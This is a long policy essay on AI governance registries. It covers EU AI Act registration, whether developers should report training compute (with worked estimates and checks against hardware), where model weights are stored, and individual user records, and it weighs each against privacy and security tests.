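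The EU is building a larger register. Its AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they are used in certain areas, such as hiring, education, welfare benefits and policing. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires developers to register such a system before selling it, and public authorities to register that they are using it. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, other users have no such duty, so a public job centre that sorts applicants with a high-risk system must register, but a supermarket using the same system need not. The Commission says the duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027.

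The European Commission's *Annex VIII* mostly requires information about the product, including the system's purpose, the data it uses, a brief account of how it works, and the countries where it is available. A public authority must also summarize its assessments of the effects on people's rights and on data protection. Anyone can search the database. The European Commission's *Article 71* limits personal data to what is necessary, such as the name and contact details of the person who registers the system. The database would therefore pass most of the five tests easily.

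Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can see. Agencies registering there can also leave out the account of how a system works and both summaries of its effects, according to *Annex II*, a copy of the form from Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe. The supervisors will therefore find less about these systems than the public will find about a system that screens job applicants.

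In November 2021 the civil liberties group European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations called for stronger safeguards in the Act, including registration of the systems that public authorities use as well as those that companies sell. Without registration, people wrongly flagged by a system might never learn that it existed, which would make it hard to challenge. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the country's data protection authority found in 2020 that its use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

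Organisations that oppose registries of citizens can support this one without contradicting themselves, because it lists police forces that are accountable to the public reading it, rather than individuals who have little power over the officials reading about them. The usual argument for secrecy is that criminals who know about a tool could learn to avoid it. That is a good reason to withhold some details of how the tool works, but a weaker reason to hide that the police have it, and it doesn't explain why the supervisors should get less information.

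The groups won part of what they wanted. The Commission's original proposal covered only developers, but the final Act also covers public authorities. Developers must register a system used in one of the listed areas even if they decide that it falls outside the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow task. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Commission tried to end this duty when it proposed simplifying the Act.

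The EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law kept the duty but, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), shortened the form. Developers no longer have to summarise in the database why they think an exemption applies, though they must still name it.

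## Should developers report training runs and training compute?

Large developers should have to tell a regulator how much computation they use in training. The figure describes a company's work, not anyone's private life, and people debating AI rules have been guessing at it. A duty to announce training runs in advance is harder to defend, because an official who dislikes a company could use the notice to obstruct the company. Both duties also need a threshold, and any fixed threshold goes out of date quickly.

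### How to work out the figure

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token needs one refinement. In many current models only some of the weights take part in processing a given token, so the calculation uses just these *active* weights, also called active parameters. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

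That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a quarter of California's 10²⁶.

The estimate covers only *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If the developer in the example generates and trains on another 10 trillion tokens in this stage, it adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 4 × 10²⁵.

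*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unless a reporting form lists the stages to include, two developers with identical models could truthfully report different figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵.

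None of these totals includes the computation used to run the finished model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some recent models keep improving at a task as their computation increases well past the most they used per task in training. A model trained with a modest amount of computation may therefore do surprisingly well for a customer who can afford to run it for a long time.

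### What a regulator could do with it

Reporting training compute is mainly useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. The law journal article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter, not as a measure of danger. Compute works as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training and others can check it afterwards.

A model's abilities are much harder to predict. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. An official who knew only the compute could not have predicted which ability would appear, but would have known which models to test.

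Figures collected over several years would also show how quickly training is becoming more efficient. If two models do equally well on the same tests and the newer one took a third of the compute, training has become three times as efficient. A legislature needs to know this to set a sensible threshold.

Notice before a training run mostly gives officials time to arrange for testers and to ask, before the weights exist, how the company plans to protect them. If governments or companies ever agreed to limit the size of training runs, advance notice would also be the obvious way to see whether anyone was about to exceed the limit.

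*Pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is worth asking for as well as compute. Kaplan (2026) discusses it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A better training method lowers the loss without using more compute, so loss reflects some progress that compute doesn't. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its pretraining loss and proposed that laboratories stop at agreed levels until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's record, though he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a regulator would probably want both numbers.

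### Can anyone check the reports?

An inspector can check a declared run by calculating how long it would take on the company's hardware and how much electricity it would use. Suppose a company trained the model in the example on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them working at 40% of capacity. The chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the required 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about 69 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 23 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

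The inspector could compare these numbers with the company's electricity and cloud bills. The technical file that the EU can request includes training time and energy consumed, which is enough for a rough check. If the company declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, it would have to explain why its chips ran for 69 days when that amount of computation needed only 26.

A gap between the compute a company reports and what its hardware could have supplied might have a good explanation, such as failed runs or unrelated experiments. An electricity bill shows how heavily the chips were used but not what they were computing. The hardware check is therefore better for establishing the most compute a company could have used than for confirming the exact amount.

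Undeclared runs are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Most of the remaining chips are presumably doing ordinary work, but an inspector who watched only these labs would probably miss more than half of the compute that someone could use to train a model.

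Such a run would not need an enormous site either. The 10,000 chips in the example could pass the EU threshold in 29 days. Their maximum speed is 10¹⁹ operations a second, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order. To find runs of this size, a government would have to monitor many more data centres or ask cloud companies about their customers. A list of customers raises much more serious privacy questions than a list of training runs.

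This also matters for proposed international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan to publish advances in training methods and rely on monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters matter too, and monitors could miss them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods are now about three times as efficient, so a copy would still take around 10²⁶. The 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for that, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting it.

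Reporting therefore works best on large companies, which have auditors and employees who might expose a lie. It does little about a developer determined to hide. This seriously limits what officials can promise, but they would still learn about most of the largest models.

### What outsiders get wrong

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticised a proposal to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said leading models use about a hundred times that amount, or roughly 10²⁷. Four days later Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

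Sacks may still be right about some models. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, and other companies have not given their figures. But specialists had overestimated too. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and halved the hardware estimate after the announcement.

The best argument for a reporting duty is that legislators have been choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs without knowing which models fall on either side, while the companies that knew had commercial reasons not to tell them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that disclosure has a competitive cost but said the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose when to report and when to stop,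 and Anthropic made its announcement while it was campaigning for the lower threshold.

Voluntary access for outside experts also has limits. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is an understandable reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from a regulator who must keep it confidential.

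Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes regular public figures on how the company divides its compute. These would help, but to compare companies, a legislator needs the same figures from each.

### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

Gains in training efficiency weaken the case for any particular threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. In two years, a developer could build a model as capable as one that California regulates today without reaching even the EU's lower threshold.

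Other estimates are lower. The law journal article cites research finding that better methods were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

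| Gain in efficiency per year | Estimate from | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until cost falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | About 44 months |
| 2.5-fold | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About 30 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |

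Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The sixfold figure may therefore exaggerate how quickly a developer with little money can catch up. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU threshold in less than four years.

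This has already affected the rules. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and lets the responsible official raise it but not lower it. The official must take better training methods into account, but these are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

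A civil libertarian might still like this arrangement. Registers tend to grow through small administrative decisions that each look reasonable, and here officials could not add more developers without a vote in Congress. But dangerous models would gradually fall outside the law if Congress did not update it. A fair compromise would let officials lower the threshold for very large companies but require legislation to cover anyone smaller.

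### Who would a lower threshold reach?

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not reach hobbyists. If a chip like those in the example rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million. But if a government lowered the threshold sixfold every year to keep covering what took 10²⁶ operations at the start, after four years it would be down to about 7.7 × 10²² operations, which costs roughly $107,000 at the same rental price. University groups and some individuals could afford that, so a rule written for a handful of corporations would by then require private people to register.

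Sacks objects to the cost for small businesses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he warned that a bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also argues that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals, so the rules might protect the companies they are meant to restrain.

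Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that avoids much of this problem. It would cover only developers that exceed 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained one large model would be exempt. McCandlish thinks the lower compute threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two compute thresholds. That is hard to confirm while the rivals keep their numbers secret.

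The money test can miss dangerous models built by small developers, and more small developers will be able to build them as methods improve. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it, and a small developer might not know how.

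It makes sense to keep the money test for a reporting duty, even though it leaves out small developers. A small developer's entry would give officials fairly little information, since a compute figure alone doesn't show what the model can do, and collecting it would turn a register of companies into one that lists people. Officials should have some other way to deal with a small developer's model that turns out to be dangerous, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

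### The five tests

A compute report from a large company does well on the five tests drawn from the German census judgment, provided the law is specific. The law can precisely state the report's purposes as choosing which models to examine and reviewing the threshold. Officials could also use information about training plans for industrial policy or military procurement, and the law should prohibit both uses unless the legislature openly adds them.

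Officials can easily show that they need developers to report the total compute used in a finished training run, because outsiders have estimated it badly. But they may not need the exact number for every purpose. A range, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, could be enough to decide whether to test a model, and it would be less useful to a rival if it leaked. Measuring efficiency requires a more precise figure, but officials could collect that later, when it has lost some of its commercial value.

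Reported items can reveal more together than separately. Anyone who knows a model's pre-training compute and number of active parameters can work out how much text the developer used, by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count. For a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result is 20 trillion tokens. A competitor who also knows the dates and the size of the cluster can reconstruct much of the training plan. A regulator that asks for these items should therefore store them separately.

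Few people need access to the filings. The EU rightly keeps them confidential while publishing a list of models. After a year or so, officials should delete plans for runs that never took place, and an independent auditor should check that they have. Officials can keep final figures longer, since their main use is to show a trend. A filing needs no personal data beyond the name and work contact details of the employee who submits it.

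A file on the largest companies would expose very little about individuals. The more serious civil liberties objection is that officials could use the file to punish a company they disliked.

### How the US government put pressure on Anthropic

The Commerce Department issued the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad.

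Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning, and finds its legal basis doubtful. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China, but its ban covered nearly every foreigner who was not a lawful US resident. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law also concerns the "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

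The government's security concern, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, was a way to bypass the safeguards that restrict Fable's use for some hacking-related tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the tip apparently came from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

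When the ban ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). On a sympathetic reading, the government found a flaw and got it fixed quickly. But the Defense Department had separately blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting that in court. Transformer observes that this history made it hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or from dislike of the company.

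Neither the Commerce Department nor the Defense Department needed a registry to act. The Commerce Department knew about Fable because Anthropic had put it on sale, and the Defense Department could blacklist a supplier without training figures. Officials who want to hurt a famous company already know who it is, whereas the Dutch population cards gave the occupiers facts about private people that would otherwise have taken a long time to collect.

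A registry could still help hostile officials act sooner. With notice of planned runs, they could target a model before customers had seen it, when few people outside the company would notice. They might not need a ban, since they could keep a disfavoured company busy with open-ended follow-up questions like those in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Details of the company's plans might also reach a better-connected rival. These are good reasons to be more cautious about requiring advance notice than about requiring figures for finished models.

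### Would a written law make this worse or better?

A written reporting duty can also protect developers by specifying what officials may ask for and what they may do with the answers. It gives a court much more to examine than an informal request does. The June order illustrates this, even though the government stretched the law to issue it. The department had to cite a legal provision, so critics could compare the letter with it, and by 23 June the company Legion Legaltech had filed a lawsuit.

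The voluntary framework that followed is an example of the informal kind. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. A developer can't easily show that officials broke rules that nobody outside the process can read. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But a company has to be willing to sue, and one that wants its next model released on time may prefer to cooperate. By June, some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

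According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), Anthropic's position is that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute. In the framework it published the same month, Anthropic suggests requiring an agency to go to court for a remedy, or allowing it to act only on listed violations. It also suggests a rule against favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' abilities or test results.

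The FRONTIER Act would write some of this into law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would register and the government would keep a public list of them. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order.

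Anthropic's draft bill goes further in protecting developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. AI safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They have a point, because a model that is helping someone attack a power grid may do its damage before a court rules. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the government act first for a short time and justify itself afterwards.

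Written limits still have gaps. The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could give another reason, such as the military-intelligence uses cited in June. The procedure would also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so the government could still restrict them using any other powers it had.

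A reporting law can at least avoid adding to those powers. It should state that a notice of a training run is not an application for permission, that the developer may start on the planned date even if no one has replied, and that unanswered follow-up questions are not grounds for delay. An official who wanted to stop the run would then need other legal authority and have to defend it in court.

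## Should developers report where model weights are kept?

Developers should not have to send a regulator a running list of where they keep their model weights. The list would be out of date almost immediately, and it would help anyone planning to steal a model. Officials can get most of the benefit by learning which organisations hold the weights, having somebody check the security, and reading the full list on the developer's premises when they have a reason to.

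### What officials would do with the list

One use of reporting where weights are kept is to check security. Someone who copies the weights gets a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An official who knew every site could send inspectors to the least secure one, or notice that a company kept a model in a country whose government might seize it.

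A central list of where weights are kept could also help police respond to a theft. If they learned that intruders had spent a month inside a hosting company's systems, they could use the list to find out within minutes which developers kept weights there. But the list would not show where the thief's copy was, and that copy matters most after a theft.

A government might also want to know who can run a dangerous model. For that purpose, an organisation's name and hardware matter more than the address where the weights are kept. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes in total, so a thief could run one copy on it. Serving millions of customers would take many more servers.

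### How quickly the list goes out of date

Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A company might run the trillion-weight model on 5,000 servers in 20 data centres, with one copy on each. If it replaces or reassigns 1% of the servers each day, 50 entries change daily, or about 4,500 between quarterly reports.

A list of the 20 sites would change much less often, since companies don't often open new data centres. But it would miss the backup drive in an office or the copy that a researcher left on a test machine, and people are most likely to forget to guard those copies.

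The EU leaves the detailed list with the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for "a secure internal registry" of every device and location where a developer stores unreleased weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The company's own software can keep this list more current than quarterly filings could. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it can protect their weights by another method but must explain to the Commission's AI Office why it works as well.

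A list of locations is meaningless for openly published weights. The Code's security duties end when a developer makes the weights available for download. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one already available, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. A reporting law should copy both exceptions. A law that covered everyone who held a copy of a published model would require every student who downloaded one to register.

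### A list worth stealing

The case against a central list is strongest if the officials are honest and the list is accurate, because a thief who obtained it would learn which leading models exist, which buildings hold them and, if the form asks about security, how well each building is protected. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's security chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but a list of so few companies could still include most of the models worth stealing.

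Suppose ten developers each keep their own list, and each has a 2% chance a year of having it stolen. Thieves would get an average of 0.2 lists a year, and would almost never get all ten in the same year if the thefts are unrelated. A central copy with the same 2% risk would add another 0.2 lists a year on average, but a single theft would take all ten. If 20 countries each demanded a copy, there would be about a 33% chance each year that at least one would lose it. These percentages are invented, but the risk grows with the number of copies whatever the true figures are.

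A thief might trick officials into handing over the records instead of breaking in. Japanese detectives obtained family registers by having someone send municipalities convincing request forms, and a clerk in an AI office could fall for a fake request that appears to come from another agency.

Defenders of a list can point out that large data centres are hard to hide and that many of their addresses are already public. A bare list of a company's buildings would therefore be of little use to a thief. A list showing which building holds a particular model, especially an unreleased one, would be more useful, because the thief would not have to try all 20 sites. Descriptions of the locks and guards would be more useful still.

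A leaked location is also easier to change than a leaked date of birth. A developer could move an unreleased model to another site within a day, but only if it knew that the list had leaked. It could not easily move the sites where it trains models or serves customers.

### What intruders have found at regulators

Regulators in other industries already hold files like these, and intruders have reached some of them.

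The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online tool where chemical plants reported their dangerous chemicals and how they protected them. An intruder had access to part of the system in late January 2024. In a letter to the companies that June, CISA (2024) said the tool held details of the plants' layouts and chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses, and their security plans. Companies had submitted such material since 2007.

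The tool also held data on 506,191 people who wanted access to sensitive parts of a plant and whom the government had therefore checked for terrorist ties. The figure comes from a notice to Congress that Grassley (2025), a US senator, attached to a letter demanding more answers. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that anyone had taken it. But according to the notice, the system was antiquated and the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Much of the information on the plants might be public anyway, according to the same notice, but the data on the people generally was not.

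CISA took the tool offline and wrote to the companies about five months later. It couldn't write to the people it had checked, because it had never had the authority to collect their addresses, so it asked the companies to pass on the warning. They were free to refuse. Collecting less data had left less to steal but made the victims harder to reach. CISA had stopped collecting data in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, so a rule requiring it to delete names it no longer needed might have spared many of these people.

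The losses at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, are better established. Hackers read about 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts between May 2023 and February 2025, according to Banking Dive. The OCC (2025) acknowledged that they included highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks also regularly send the OCC reports on their computer security and its weak points. Two months after discovering the breach, the agency had not told the banks whether the hackers had those reports too.

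JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Bank of America reportedly did the same, while Citigroup continued. S&P Global notes that the alternatives, such as paper or flash drives, are less efficient. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, said the banks' refusal signalled a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them. AI companies might react in the same way to a rule like the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have had them email their quarterly reports.

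The third intrusion, at the US Treasury, is weaker evidence about business secrets. In December 2024 the department told the Senate that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had reached unclassified documents on its staff's computers (US Treasury, 2024). Lyngaas's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* reported that the hackers had targeted the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It was not clear at the time what they had taken. Officials worried that even unclassified documents could provide useful intelligence when pieced together. A list of data centres could be dangerous for the same reason. China denies carrying out such attacks. In January 2025 the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on a Shanghai-based hacker, which may deter others but can't bring the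 documents back.

None of these agencies reported that anyone had used the files to attack a chemical plant or a bank, so the worst version of the objection remains a prediction. But all three had trouble working out what they had lost, and an AI developer in the banks' position wouldn't know whether to move its models. CISA's job includes protecting other agencies' networks, so a new AI office probably wouldn't guard its files much better than CISA did.

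### Lighter duties

A law could require developers to name the *custodians* of each model, meaning every organisation that holds a usable copy. A typical entry might list the developer, two cloud companies and an outside testing group, and might change a few times a year. If one of the cloud companies were hacked, officials could look up which developers to warn. They wouldn't know which building held the weights or whether there were stray copies inside an organisation. The 2023 US order similarly required companies to report who possessed their weights. A leak of these reports would mostly reveal business relationships, many of which the companies have already announced.

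Developers could also certify how well they protect the weights. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should usually be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached SL3. That may no longer be true, but it suggests why officials might not want to take a developer's word for its own security.

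Officials who receive a certificate learn the result but not how the company achieved it. They can't judge the security for themselves and have to trust an assessor who may have visited a year ago. The grades would need protection too, since a thief who learned that one company was at SL2 and its rivals were at SL4 would know which to target first.

The EU collects much more than a grade. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office access to a report describing the attackers it expects and all the security measures it has taken. The developer can't black out passages unless national security law requires it. The European Commission therefore doesn't collect the addresses, but it does collect information that a thief would probably value more, depending on how much detail developers provide. Because the Code requires only access, officials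 could read the security chapter on the developer's own system and keep no copy.

A duty to report thefts promptly is the easiest to defend, because the regulator holds no information useful to a thief until after a theft. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. California's version is too narrow because it counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the stolen model may have been in use for months.

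But a reporting duty does not prevent theft, and it depends on the company noticing. The intruders at the OCC went undetected for well over a year, until Microsoft spotted them. A five-day deadline that starts only on discovery is of little use after a delay that long.

### Inspection on site

After the OCC breach, some banks stopped sending information to the agency electronically, but the OCC said its examiners working inside the banks still had access to what they needed. AI inspectors could likewise read a developer's internal list at its offices and compare it with what they find on the machines, looking for problems the developer has missed.

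They wouldn't have to check every machine. If 2% of a company's 5,000 servers held copies that were missing from its list, a random check of 150 servers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one server held an unlisted copy, the same check would have a 3% chance of finding it. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting careless habits but would probably miss a single hidden copy.

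McKernon and colleagues point to nuclear materials, for which the United States combines a national registry of products with regular inspections of their manufacturers. The comparison is useful but limited, because an inspector can detect stolen uranium by weighing the remaining stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. AI inspectors would learn more from records of who had opened or copied the weights than from counting the copies.

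An inspection can also create the kind of file it was supposed to avoid. The OCC and the banks exchange documents that include the results of security examinations, and some bank officials feared that the hackers had read them. An AI inspector should leave the detailed findings with the company and take away only the result and a deadline for fixing any problems. Officials then could not compare companies closely from their desks. They would also need enough qualified inspectors, which an agency as short of staff as the EU's AI Office would struggle to provide.

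The people who guard the weights need privacy as well. Under the Code, developers should run background checks on employees and contractors who might have access to unreleased models, and keep the number of people with direct access small. They don't have to send the names to the AI Office, which is sensible because spies could use the names as easily as the building's address. A government may sometimes need to check names against files that companies can't see, as CISA did, but it could delete each name once that person no longer has access.

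### Could officials track the chips instead?

Some researchers would rather have governments track AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that trained models are easy to share and hard to control, while chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They discuss an international chip registry as one option, though they disagree among themselves about which of their options would be desirable.

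Belfield describes how such a system might develop, starting with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number. Auditors would track each chip from owner to owner and make random checks. Later the chips themselves might report their location, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with them. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be running an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

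A register of AI chips would help to enforce export controls and find undeclared training runs. It would not show where weights are kept, because a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive with no AI chip nearby. It might show who could run a stolen model on a large scale. But Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of computing, partly to protect privacy, and a thief with one server would probably be exempt. Dropping the exemption for that reason would be a mistake, because monitoring every small owner of AI chips would put many private people on a government register.

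A chip registry would also partly recreate the list of sites. Anyone who obtained it could see where the largest clusters were and guess which models ran on them. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that strategic and commercial information could leak. The registry would still be easier to keep accurate than a list of where weights are kept, because chips, unlike weights, can't be copied.

### The five tests

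The table applies the tests drawn from the German census judgment to a list of exact locations and to each of the lighter duties.

| Duty | Purpose | Necessity | Linkage | Access | Deletion and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact locations | Clear for security checks, vaguer for knowing who can run a model | Weak, since lighter duties do most of the work | Dangerous alongside security plans or staff names | Hard to limit, because police and intelligence agencies would want it too | Old entries pile up with every move |
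| Naming custodians | Warning the right companies after a breach | Good | Shows business relationships | A few officials | Delete once an organisation gives up its copy |
| Certifying a security level | Checking protection | Good if the standard is sound | A low grade marks a target | Grades need to stay confidential | Replace at each review |
| Reporting thefts | Responding to a theft | Strong | Little to link before a theft | Investigators and affected companies | Delete details when the case closes |
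| Inspection on site | Checking protection and finding stray copies | Strong | Low if the findings stay with the company | Named inspectors | Keep only results and deadlines |

Of these duties, reporting exact locations is the hardest to justify as necessary. Its main advantage over the others is speed, because officials would already have the addresses in an emergency. That could matter if a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its own systems. A law could instead prepare for such cases by requiring each developer to keep its internal list up to date, store a second copy away from its main systems, and produce the list within a few hours of a written demand.

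An official demand for the addresses where a developer keeps a model's weights should name the model and give a reason, such as a suspected theft, and officials should have to delete the addresses when the matter is closed. They would then hold the locations of one company's model for a few weeks, rather than the locations of every leading model permanently. An independent auditor should review the demands each year, because an agency could build a central list by demanding every developer's list each month.

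## Should developers report what individual users do?

Developers should not have to send governments their records of individual users. They should publish totals for misuse, and it is reasonable to require them to tell the police if they come across a credible threat to someone's life. A much broader requirement would create the closest thing in AI to a personal registry, and most people in it would have done nothing wrong.

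More than a billion people use AI, at least eight times as many as appear in Japan's koseki (family register), and they tell chatbots far more than families have to report to the register. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people, some of whom may not have told anyone else.

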